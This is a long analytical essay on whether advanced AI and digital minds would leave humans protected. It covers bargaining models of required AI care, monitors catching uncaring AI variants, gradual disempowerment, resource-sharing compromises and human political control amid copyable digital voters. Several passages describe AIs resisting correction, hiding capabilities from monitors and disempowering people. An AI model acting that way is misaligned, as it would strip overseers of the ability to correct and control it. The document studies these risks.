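Required care approaches its maximum of 1 only if the AI's goal is insatiable, so that the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing relative to their value to people. An AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. An AI whose goal needs only 90 per cent of all resources could give people 1 per cent without giving up anything it needs, so the slightest care would be enough.

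In Mohseni's tests, the care required depended heavily on this assumption. Among 294 combinations with high independence, high AI bargaining power and a high cost of conflict for people, the median care required was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 when that value stayed fixed. With a fixed value, no combination required as much as 0.9. Mohseni cites arguments that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but those arguments don't establish that AI systems will have such goals, or that the value of resources to an AI will keep growing as it becomes more capable, which Mohseni also has to assume.

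Required care also stays at 0.73 if resources become more productive for people as fast as the AI becomes more capable. Mohseni doubts that human productivity could keep up forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce these needs only so far. Even if people needed few resources, that would not give an uncaring AI a reason to keep them alive. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this point about the small amount of sunlight the Earth needs.

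The figures for care depend on the choice of units. An AI's goal output and human wellbeing have no common scale, so Mohseni had to pick one. Rescaling human wellbeing to make every human payoff a hundred times as large would lower the table's figure of 0.996 to 0.73 without changing anything in the world. It would therefore be a mistake to read 0.73 as "73 per cent aligned" or to test an AI against it. In any fixed units, however, required care still approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI's goal is insatiable.

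An AI also has to care about the right thing. One trained to care about people may instead care about something easier to measure, such as how satisfied they say they are. Mohseni represents this with a measure that only partly tracks the human payoff. If the AI gives this measure a weight of 0.9 but only half of it reflects how people actually fare, the outcome is the same as if the AI gave the human payoff itself a weight of about 0.82.

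People may also want to keep the ability to correct the AI. Barnett, whose case for AI rights appeared in the previous section, also argues that an AI with a limited goal has little reason to harm people, because satisfying them takes few resources. Mohseni agrees for the case where people care only about what they consume. But if no amount of consumption could make up for losing all control, some care is necessary even when the AI's goal is limited, because an AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction. Suppose people put a weight of 0.3 on control, the AI's goal is fully met, and people with full control would correct the AI half the time. If the AI has all the bargaining power, its level of care must be about 0.63 for it to accept their control. If they would correct it 90 per cent of the time, the level must be 0.75. More effective oversight requires more care because it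 gives the AI more reason to resist.

### Whether care would survive competition between AIs

The digital population would contain many variants of many systems, and the mix could change quickly. Mohseni supposes that each variant grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A caring variant that gives people 1 per cent of its resources keeps 99 per cent, while an uncaring variant keeps everything unless monitors catch it. Mohseni counts as a sanction any loss that a variant suffers for being uncaring, whether a monitor takes its resources, a developer retires it or its customers leave.

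Uncaring variants spread if the expected sanction is smaller than the share of resources that caring variants give away. Suppose caring variants give away 1 per cent, and monitors take half the resources of every uncaring variant they detect. If monitors detect 1 per cent of uncaring variants, the expected loss is 0.5 per cent, so uncaring variants spread. They die out if monitors detect more than 2 per cent of them, because the expected loss then exceeds 1 per cent.

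That threshold is low, and even below it, with detection at 1 per cent, uncaring variants grow only half a percentage point faster per round. Starting from one in a hundred, they would need about 920 rounds to become half the population, so the speed of the change depends on how long a round lasts. A smaller gift also needs less policing, so care would be easier to preserve if supporting people took fewer resources.

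The danger grows if AIs do the monitoring. Suppose only caring variants monitor, and they would detect 5 per cent of uncaring variants if nearly every AI were caring. The detection rate then falls as caring variants become rarer. Uncaring variants still die out when they make up less than 60 per cent of the population, but they take over above that level. Mohseni therefore wants monitors from outside the population they watch. Detection may also get worse as AIs become more capable, particularly if they have reasons to hide what they can do.

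Competition can reduce AIs' support for people even when every AI cares about them to some degree. When one AI supports people, the others that care about them benefit without giving anything, so each would prefer that another AI give. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives only once every AI that cares more has given everything it has, so the more caring AIs shrink while the less caring ones grow. If even one AI with resources cares less than a lone AI would need to in order to keep people above the baseline, the human share eventually falls to a level that only matches the baseline, or lower, and one well-intentioned AI would not be enough to prevent this.

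Mohseni repeated the earlier path with a mixed population in which four-fifths of the AIs began with a care of at least 0.99. Average human wellbeing fell below the baseline three-quarters of the way along when the mix was fixed, and less than a third of the way along when selection between variants was fast. The earlier fall depends on selection favouring AIs that keep more for themselves, but developers might choose variants on other grounds. A company that sells AI services has reason to retire a model that takes resources from its customers, which makes this kind of selection more like animal breeding than evolution in the wild.

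### Assumptions that carry the conclusion

Mohseni's case depends heavily on the trends he assumes. If new kinds of work for people kept appearing, AI might never become independent enough for trade to stop protecting them. If people's ability to do damage grew along with AI, they could keep deterring it. The formulas show what would follow from each trend, but they aren't evidence that it will occur.

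An AI's full independence from people would make them poorer only if the AI also wanted resources they use, as an AI with an insatiable goal would.

The most important omission concerns Hanson's argument for shared law. Hanson expects digital minds to protect human property because they fear for their own. In Mohseni's terms, punishment by other digital minds would be a cost of conflict for any AI that robbed people. Mohseni expects the cost of conflict to shrink because people's power to do damage will fall behind the AI's output. But digital minds that punish one another would become more powerful along with those they punish, so this cost need not shrink. Most of the results treat the digital population as one party, so they don't settle whether a divided population would protect people for selfish reasons. They apply much more directly to copies that share a goal and act together.

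Treating humans and AI as two parties also hides differences among people. Mohseni finds that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI cannot buy elsewhere, so people could be doing well on average while most were not. If AI systems remain tools, "care" refers to their owners' concern for everyone else.

### When institutions stop needing people

People might lose their protection even if no AI has goals of its own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without them. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think that the systems' need for human work and thought does more to keep them serving people, and that this effect is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without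 that need.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy, and around 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Firms produce what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach households, and firms would have less reason to serve them. No one would have to plan this shift, because firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster rivals, and people would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take.

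States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to one funded by oil revenue, which needs less from its citizens and risks less by ignoring them. A state with automated police could also stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that badly damaged the people who held it tended to disappear when their community failed. If AI systems write, spread and consume most of a culture, an ideology hostile to people could survive without human followers.

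These systems might not correct one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government taxed AI to pay everyone an income, people would depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. AI companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people remain prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. The worse case is absolute disempowerment, in which AI activity drives up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Only absolute disempowerment would put people below the baseline in Mohseni's main model, where the human payoff depends on resources alone. Losing influence while growing richer would count as a loss only in the version of the model where people also value control.

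The argument also gives reason to doubt that care would be enough. Every AI might do exactly what its owner asked while the economy as a whole became less and less suited to human life. An AI that serves a company faithfully may care a great deal about the company's owners and not at all about anyone else. The protection required in Mohseni's model would have to cover people in general, and training each system to serve its user does not provide that.

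A critic replies that this process would leave some people very powerful. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, people would still own capital after their wages disappeared, and governments could tax AIs' earnings. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and the group would be small enough to agree on a way to prevent it. The notes estimate that all people losing power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

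This objection is strong against the claim that *everyone* would lose power, but it gives most people little reassurance. A small group of owners with fully independent AI would need the rest of humanity no more than Mohseni's AI does. The owners might care more about other people than an AI would, but everyone else would still depend on that care for protection.

The gradual accounts also assume, as *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) points out, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If weakened economies and governments could no longer support AI development, the process might stall while AI still needed people.

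### Millidge's reply

The AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts that people would lose power but doubts that this would be so bad for them. In an earlier essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge argued that people's share of wealth would shrink rapidly even if they owned everything at first, although almost all of them might be far richer than today. Millidge expected human political power to outlast economic power, and welfare payments to pass on some of the gains.

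Millidge has since answered the gradual disempowerment thesis by arguing that ordinary people already have little power. Each does a job that someone else could do, buys too little to move any price and casts a vote that almost never decides an election. Scientists and companies develop new technology without consulting them. Most people are still reasonably happy, because they find meaning in family, friends and work. Millidge asks why they should care whether the distant bankers, engineers and officials who shape their lives are people or AIs. Aristocrats lost their power in the industrial revolution, yet their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did.

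The reply works better against the loss of influence than against the loss of protection. One worker has no power over an employer, but the employer still needs workers. Similarly, a government can ignore any single voter but still has to worry about millions of them. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with this collective dependence, which could disappear without anyone feeling more powerless than before. The comfortable future also assumes that people would still receive some of the output, through property or redistribution, which is the point in dispute.

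Millidge gives reasons to think AIs might protect people. AIs may respect existing property because doing so is an obvious rule for everyone to settle on, and because the human share would be less worth taking as it shrinks. Some AIs may support people out of curiosity, out of respect for their origins or to show other AIs that they can be trusted. Millidge points out that rich societies spend about 30 per cent of their income on welfare and about 0.1 per cent on foreign aid, and that a rich enough digital civilisation could support people with far less. Foreign aid is the closer comparison, since its recipients cannot vote in the countries that pay for it. In the example where people need 1 per cent of all resources, receiving 0.1 per cent would leave them well short.

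If many AIs with different goals shared power, not all of them would have to care about people, because a few generous ones could support everyone. If a single AI dominated, Millidge expects that people would receive nothing unless it was successfully aligned with them, which is close to Mohseni's conclusion.

With many AIs, the outcome depends on how hard they compete. Intense competition would gradually eliminate whatever they gave to people, as it does in Mohseni's model of selection. Millidge thinks AIs could avoid this because they can copy themselves with almost no errors, which leaves little variation for selection to act on, and because they would have their own reasons to prevent a race that used up resources they wanted for other things. If they succeeded, AIs that kept more for themselves would no longer displace the generous ones, and a small amount of care in a few places could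 support people for a very long time.

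## The case for giving people a tiny share of a vast economy

The generous AIs that Millidge imagines would give away very little of what they had. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes a possible settlement that relies on how small such a gift could be. Digital minds would get almost all resources and people would get a tiny share, which each side might find nearly as good as having everything.

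Most of the writers discussed so far worry that digital minds would take what belongs to people. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether digital minds might have the better claim to it.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain far more from any sacrifice than their victims lose. Utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize total wellbeing, seems to require us to sacrifice everyone to them. Nozick considered this an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build such beings, which they call super-beneficiaries.

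Besides cheap copying, low running costs and high speed, "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes several ways to design a mind that gets more wellbeing from the same resources. Human pleasures evolved because they led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and most of them fade with repetition. A designer could leave out the boredom, and might also make the pleasures stronger than any human ones. A few seconds in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no meal or mating improves its reproductive prospects as much in so short a time. Natural selection may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure, an imbalance that a designed mind need not have.

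If wellbeing means getting what one wants, a designer could give a mind wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If it means having knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind could have more of each than a human does. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient at producing welfare only by coincidence. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare from the same resources, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would.

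Some of these routes look doubtful. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, points out that large numbers don't make any single mind more efficient. It adds that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of different things. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "1,000 times" means anything here.

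That forecast covers only a decade, whereas Shulman and Bostrom are considering fully developed technology. Their argument also doesn't depend on digital minds having extraordinary pleasures. If digital minds matter morally as much as people do and need a hundredth of the resources to stay alive, the same resources do far more good when they go to digital minds.

### Who would have the stronger claim

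Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would give them everything and let humanity die out when it was no longer useful. Few people accept this. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best results. On these theories, people usually have no duty to give away all they own, and others may not take it from them.

Shulman and Bostrom think that rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Many people believe in equal welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to have children, and together these would move most money and power to a population that can copy itself. One could instead argue for favouring humans, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that earlier societies used similar arguments to justify racial oppression. Loyalty to one's community might not favour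 humans either, since someone may have closer ties to an AI colleague than to a human stranger on another continent.

Shulman and Bostrom find it plausible to give existing people some extra moral weight, which would justify setting aside something for them and leaving the rest for new minds. Some philosophers go further and hold that morality gives us reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people. If they are right, perhaps people should never create super-beneficiaries, since nobody would have a duty to create them and doing so would be wrong if it harmed people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom find this view less plausible, objecting that a strict version would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change.

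### The compromise

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to people, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and people 0.01 per cent. For a utilitarian who adds up everyone's wellbeing, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as giving people everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger than today's.

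The split would therefore suit someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right, as well as rivals who don't know which of them will win. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) had already suggested that agents with different values may do better on average by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. Suppose people and digital minds each have an even chance of winning such a fight. Fighting gives each side half of its best outcome on average, while the split gives people 90 per cent of theirs and digital minds 99.99 per cent. Setting aside the damage from fighting, the digital side should refuse only if its chance of winning is above 99.99 per cent. A digital population certain to win would need some other reason to agree.

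The figure of 0.01 per cent is only an example. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively offer three minimum allocations, and consider the case for each weaker than the one before:

- Everyone should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", with the option of developing beyond human limits.
- Everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them.
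- Existing humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent, of all accessible natural resources and wealth, with broad distribution.

A quadrillionth each for eight billion people is 0.0008 per cent in total, about a twelfth of the share in the compromise. Ten per cent is a thousand times the compromise share. A guaranteed standard of living costs a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows, while a guaranteed share makes people richer along with everyone else but doesn't ensure a minimum standard of living if growth is disappointing.

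### Would people find it 90 per cent as good?

*Questions about and Objections* notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain where the 90 per cent figure comes from. They presumably mean that once people are very rich, more resources add little to their lives. How little they add is crucial, as some made-up numbers will show.

Suppose the economy grows a millionfold while the number of people stays the same. A 0.01 per cent share would then be 100 times everything the world produces today. One common assumption is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling adds the same amount. The small share would then give people only a third of the gain over today that the whole economy would, because ln 100 is a third of ln 1,000,000. If wellbeing instead equals 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, doubling today's consumption would bring people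 halfway from today's wellbeing to the maximum. The small share would then give them 99 per cent of the gain they would get from the whole economy.

| Growth of the economy | People's consumption with a 0.01% share | Value of the share, if wellbeing is logarithmic | Value of the share, if wellbeing is 1 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | Same as today | 0% | 0% |
| 100,000-fold | 10 times today's | 20% | 90% |
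| Millionfold | 100 times today's | 33% | 99% |
| Trillionfold | 100 million times today's | 67% | Almost 100% |

With less than 10,000-fold growth, the split would leave people poorer than they are now. If wellbeing is logarithmic in consumption, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰ before the small share was worth 90 per cent as much as the whole. With millionfold growth, the small share would be worth a third as much as the whole if wellbeing is measured from today's consumption, or half as much if it is measured from a hundredth of that.

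It is hard to say which curve is closer to the truth. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, accepts that what people want for themselves usually levels off quickly. But it notes that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies, or insist on having more monuments than a rival. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn in a year, which is weak evidence that very rich people still find uses of their own for money. *Questions about and Objections* points out that Bostrom himself had earlier suggested that advanced technology might offer people new and expensive ways to live much better.

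A person who uploaded, for example, could go on wanting more wealth long after a biological neighbour had enough. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind that pays for faster hardware gets more subjective years of life. The 90 per cent claim is most plausible for people who stay biological and don't mind how rich others are.

### Trade between modest and insatiable aims

Trade works best when one side gains little from more resources past a certain point while the other keeps gaining. In an example from Forethought, most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority takes the Milky Way, the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, and both get almost everything they want. It also helps if the parties care about different places or times. People might want the Earth soon, while patient digital minds might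 be content with distant galaxies later.

Nash's bargaining solution shows how this could affect the human share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the economy will grow a millionfold only if both sides agree. Otherwise people stay at today's level and the digital side gets nothing. If both sides' gains rise in proportion to resources, they split the economy about equally. If human wellbeing is instead logarithmic, people get about 8 per cent. If it is 1 − 1/*c*, they get 0.1 per cent, which is still 1,000 times today's total. People whose wants level off quickly get a smaller share, but they also give up less of the wellbeing they could have gained.

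All three results are well above 0.01 per cent, but they rest on the assumption that the digital side gets nothing without a deal. An uncaring digital side that could secure 99.995 per cent of everything alone would refuse even the 0.01 per cent split.

Two insatiable parties usually have less to offer each other, because whatever one uses is lost to the other. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical exception, in which people would each spend everything on simulations of themselves but also value a common good a thousandth as much. If pooling their resources gets each of them a million times as much of the common good, they all end up a thousand times better off by their own standards. People and insatiable digital minds could make a similar deal if they found something that both valued.

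The timing of the bargain matters too. Forethought argues that if people bargained now, many could get most of what they want from goods that are easy to supply. Once they were very rich, they might be left with wants that never level off and are much harder to satisfy.

Threats could spoil all of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, and whatever Bob does, he may end up worse off than if Alice had never existed. A digital faction could likewise threaten to create minds that suffer, and the people who cared most about suffering would be the easiest to extort. Forethought argues that if suffering outweighs happiness, or takes fewer resources to produce, the future could lose most of its value even if parties used only a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats. Forethought isn't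 confident that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats. Shulman and Bostrom would include limits on the efficient production of misery in any settlement, even if people had to give something up.

### Keeping the deal

Shulman and Bostrom think a good split is easier to describe than to maintain once people are heavily outnumbered. In *Propositions*, they doubt that anyone could expect to live out a normal life if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened at their historical rate, sped up to match a digital society. As an illustration, in a society that moves a thousand times as fast, one upheaval a century would become ten a year, or 800 in an 80-year life. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) also expresses doubt that people could keep their autonomy in a world with super-beneficiaries, even with policies designed to protect them.

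Shulman and Bostrom suggest building treaty bots, which are AIs that enforce an agreement, and creating a supermajority of digital minds that live very well and want to preserve the settlement. These minds would design their successors to want the same, which matters if operators replace most of the population every year.

This brings the proposal close to Mohseni's position, since people would again depend on what digital minds want. A small share does make their support easier to sustain. In Mohseni's model of competition between variants, minds that support people would give away only 0.01 per cent of their resources. If monitors took half the resources of every defector they caught, they could stop defectors from spreading by catching just over one in 5,000. Without monitors, defectors would need about 46,000 rounds to grow from one in a hundred to half the population. A design mistake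 would be more dangerous than slow selection, because every copy of a new model could have the same flaw from the day of its release.

### The ethics of designing minds that agree

Shulman and Bostrom consider whether it would be wrong to shape new minds so precisely that they are sure to consent. They ask how we would judge the same treatment of human children. In their view, two beings that function alike and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Parents routinely teach children to respect their elders, but editing a child's genes to produce that respect would be more controversial. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Michael Sandel, who worry that such detailed control is wrong in itself, especially when it bypasses the child's own mind and will.

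They reply that a digital mind, unlike a child, may have no natural character for its makers to leave alone. Programmers have to give it some goals, so it seems reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. An engineered child might also grow up guilty or frustrated if its deeper inclinations clashed with the engineered ones. Engineers might be able to build a digital mind without that conflict, or give it a respect for people that hardly affected its other pursuits.

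Even if programmers can't avoid choosing, as the first part of this reply holds, that doesn't entitle them to choose whatever suits their own species. Parents have to pick some school for a child, but it would still be wrong to pick one that trained the child to be a servant. A better defence is that a digital mind gives up little under the settlement if it lives very well and belongs to a population with 99.99 per cent of all resources.

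Engineered consent could also hide far worse arrangements. Forethought points out that designers could make minds that enjoy servitude and never complain, though the servitude might still be bad. Bostrom and Shulman agree that consent is a weak safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself into an exploited underclass. They would avoid creating any mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

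*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that sentient digital minds should at least be able to state their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that they want to leave their circumstances. Minds with these abilities could come to oppose the settlement and say so. Their support would therefore be less certain than that of minds built to agree, but much better evidence that the settlement was fair.

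### Digital minds with human values

Even digital minds that shared human values might reduce the human share, because most people want resources to go where they do more good. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical case, the energy that sustains one person could support 120 digital minds, so the energy that sustains eight billion people could support nearly a trillion. A humane digital majority would have to weigh those lives against ours. Suppose that a small group of people today each needed a billion dollars a year to live decently. Others would help up to a point, but many would start to ask what else the money could do, and whether the group should keep having children.

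The small size of a 0.01 per cent share doesn't answer this objection, because that share could support an enormous number of digital minds. Ordinary human partiality might not help either, because if digital minds inherited our habit of putting our own communities first, many of them would favour other digital minds.

The claim that human wants level off could even be used to argue for further cuts. In the economy that has grown a millionfold, with wellbeing equal to 1 − 1/*c*, reducing people from 100 times today's consumption to 10 times would free nine-tenths of their share but lower their gain only from 99 to 90 per cent of the maximum. A well-meaning majority could find that reasonable and then consider another cut.

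Human values also include reasons to leave people's share alone. Shulman and Bostrom mention that societies accept the high cost of supporting the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. Digital minds might be grateful to the species that made them, or value it because it was rare. Respect for property would be a firmer barrier to repeated cuts, because owners don't usually have to prove that nobody else could make better use of what they own. But people would then be relying on a property rule, much as Hanson proposes, and the small size of their share would help mainly because digital minds would give up little by keeping that rule.

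## The case for keeping political control in human hands

A property rule lasts only while those who can change it want to keep it. In a democracy, voters have that power, and nearly all of them could be digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would then give digital minds control of public payments and the system of property rights. Humans could try to prevent this by limiting digital votes, digital reproduction or the creation of such minds, but they would have to act while they still make the rules.

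### How copying breaks one person, one vote

An operator could copy a digital mind in minutes, and the copies would probably vote alike, whereas a human voter takes about eighteen years to raise and may not vote as the parents do. Suppose 100 million people vote in an election and one candidate leads by 2 million. If a digital voter costs $5 a day to run, the other side could overturn the result by running about 2 million copies for a day. That would cost about $10 million, less than many national campaigns spend on advertising. Requiring five years' residence before a first vote would raise the cost to about $18 billion, but copies that earned enough to cover their running costs during those years would cost their maker nothing.

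Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) warns that a single company, rather than the digital minds themselves, could gain political power by creating huge numbers of digital voters.

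The rule also assumes that officials can count voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, point out that an artificial person might split into any number of duplicates and later merge them back into one. If it split into a million the day before an election and merged the day after, it would not be obvious how many votes it should have had.

### A basic income divided among copies

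Many people propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose a fund pays 10 billion people $10,000 a year each, or $100 trillion. If 990 billion digital minds join on equal terms and the fund stays the same size, each of the trillion recipients gets $100 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind but is too little for a person to live on.

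An equal payment would also encourage more copying. If a digital mind in this example costs $50 a year to run, each new one at first brings in $50 more than it costs, so adding more is profitable until there are 2 trillion claimants and the payment has fallen to $50. Shulman and Bostrom expect an equal payment to fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for people, because nearly all of it would go to digital minds, which would be much cheaper to sustain.

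Economic growth helps only if the fund grows as fast as the number of claimants. To keep everyone at $10,000, each new digital mind would have to bring in another $10,000. If competition pushes digital wages down to running costs, taxing those wages would raise almost nothing, and the money would have to come from land, machines and company profits. Human population growth could also strain a welfare system, but Bostrom and Shulman note that this would take a very long time, whereas digital reproduction would require regulation almost at once.

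### Rules for voters who can copy themselves

The simplest remedy is to let only biological humans vote. AI Frontiers suggests that banning only AI voting would deal with the danger of copied voters better than banning every kind of legal status for AIs. It would make copying useless for winning elections, and human voters could reserve the basic income for people. But a woman who had her brain emulated would lose her vote on the day of the procedure, even though she remembered voting in every previous election. In the example above, 10 billion people would also govern 990 billion minds that had no say. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs may find people easy to persuade, so humans might keep their votes but lose control. They suggest guardian AIs to screen what people see, but people would then rely on the guardians.

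Shulman and Bostrom also suggest requiring anyone who makes a duplicate to share their vote with it. A mind and its 999 copies would then each have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would gain the group nothing. But someone would have to decide what counts as a copy. A company could train a million slightly different minds with the same political views and claim a million votes. Counting agents by their goals, as Arbel and colleagues propose for legal liability, would prevent this, but it would be a poor rule for elections, because human members of a political party share many goals and should still have a vote each. Vote-sharing also wouldn't keep humans in the majority if distinct digital minds came to outnumber them.

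Limits on reproduction would deal with the problem earlier. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring the maker of a new mind to deposit a bond that covers its needs, or setting a quota of permits. A bond protects the basic income but not elections, because a rich faction could pay to create as many voters as it liked. A quota can protect both for a time. If the human and digital populations start out equal, the human one stays constant and permits let the digital one grow by 2 per cent a year, the human share of the total would fall to 1 per cent in about 230 years.

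Enforcing a quota would require a lot of surveillance. Bostrom and Shulman think society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime it finds and then deletes its other memories of the search. A quota would also have to cover every country, because a country that ignored it would gain workers and perhaps soldiers.

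People could instead have a separate legislative chamber with a veto, as minorities have in some divided countries. A law would then need a majority of all voters and the consent of the human chamber, however few people there were. The veto would protect rights that people already had, but it could only stop new laws. If prices doubled while the basic income stayed at the same number of dollars, it would buy half as much, and there would be no new law for people to block.

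### When a small bloc of votes matters

A minority may not need a veto if larger groups compete for its support. The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, measures how much a bloc's votes matter. If blocs join a coalition one at a time, the bloc that first brings it up to a majority is pivotal. A bloc's power is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

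Suppose two digital blocs have 49 votes each, humans have 2, and a majority is 51. No bloc has a majority alone, but any two do together, so the second bloc to join a coalition always completes the majority. Each bloc is second in two of the six orders in which the three could join, so humans have as much power as a bloc with more than twenty times their votes. If the digital blocs have 60 and 38 votes instead, the larger one has a majority alone and humans have no power.

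| Votes (digital A, digital B, people) | Needed to pass a law | Power of A | Power of B | Power of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | 51 votes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 60, 38, 2 | 51 votes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60, 38, 2 | 67 votes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 60, 38, 2 | 51 votes and people's consent | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Requiring a two-thirds majority gives humans no power here, because the two digital blocs need each other's votes but not the human votes. A veto raises humans' power from zero to one half.

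Without a veto, people with 2 per cent of the votes can change the outcome only if the two digital blocs are within about two points of each other, or about one point if people have 1 per cent. Either bloc could also end that balance by making more voters, so people's influence depends on limits on copying as well as on disagreement among digital minds. If the other 98 per cent of the votes were instead split equally among 98 independent digital voters, people would have about 2 per cent of the power, matching their share of the votes.

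Even a third of the power would not make people safe, because the index treats every order as equally likely, whatever the blocs want. Two digital blocs that disagree about everything else might both want to cut payments to people, and their combined 98 votes would be enough to do so.

### Not creating the minds

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would avoid the problem by not creating such minds. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argued in 2010 that beings with far greater moral status, power or potential for wellbeing could claim people's resources, perhaps all of them. In his view, this gives people a moral reason, at least from a human standpoint, to oppose creating them.

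This remedy has an advantage over a human-only franchise, because digital minds that are never created aren't denied a vote. But it also gives up the good lives they might have had. Shulman and Bostrom note that this would be a drastic loss on many views that value creating good lives.

How much else people would have to give up depends on whether such minds would appear by accident. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect artificial persons to exist only if developers deliberately design systems with the necessary capacities. If they are right, developers could build very capable AI without creating artificial persons. They quote the Pro-Human AI Declaration, endorsed by many political and civil organisations, which says that nobody should design AI systems that deserve personhood. But if the necessary capacities came with general ability, avoiding such minds would mean giving up much of the technology.

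In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on artificial superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop development elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It was still in committee in early November and has little chance of passing in the present Congress.

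The ban defines superintelligence by what a system can do, but Agar is also concerned with the rights a digital being could claim. A trillion copies of a mind with ordinary human abilities could outvote people and exhaust their basic income even if none of the copies were superintelligent. The ban would cover them only if regulators treated the whole population as a single system that could disempower humanity.

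### What digital minds could claim

If digital minds matter morally, they could object to most of these limits. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that minds alike in function and experience have equal moral status, regardless of what they run on (the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination) or how they came to exist (the Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination). The principles are mainly meant to stop digital minds from becoming an abused lower caste.

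There may be exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, so that a pet or a baby matters more than its abilities alone would justify. Equal status also does not always require equal treatment. A parent may put their own child first without thinking that other children matter less. Bostrom and Shulman also allow practical reasons to override equal treatment. For example, if someone illegally mass-produced copies, the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive to make more.

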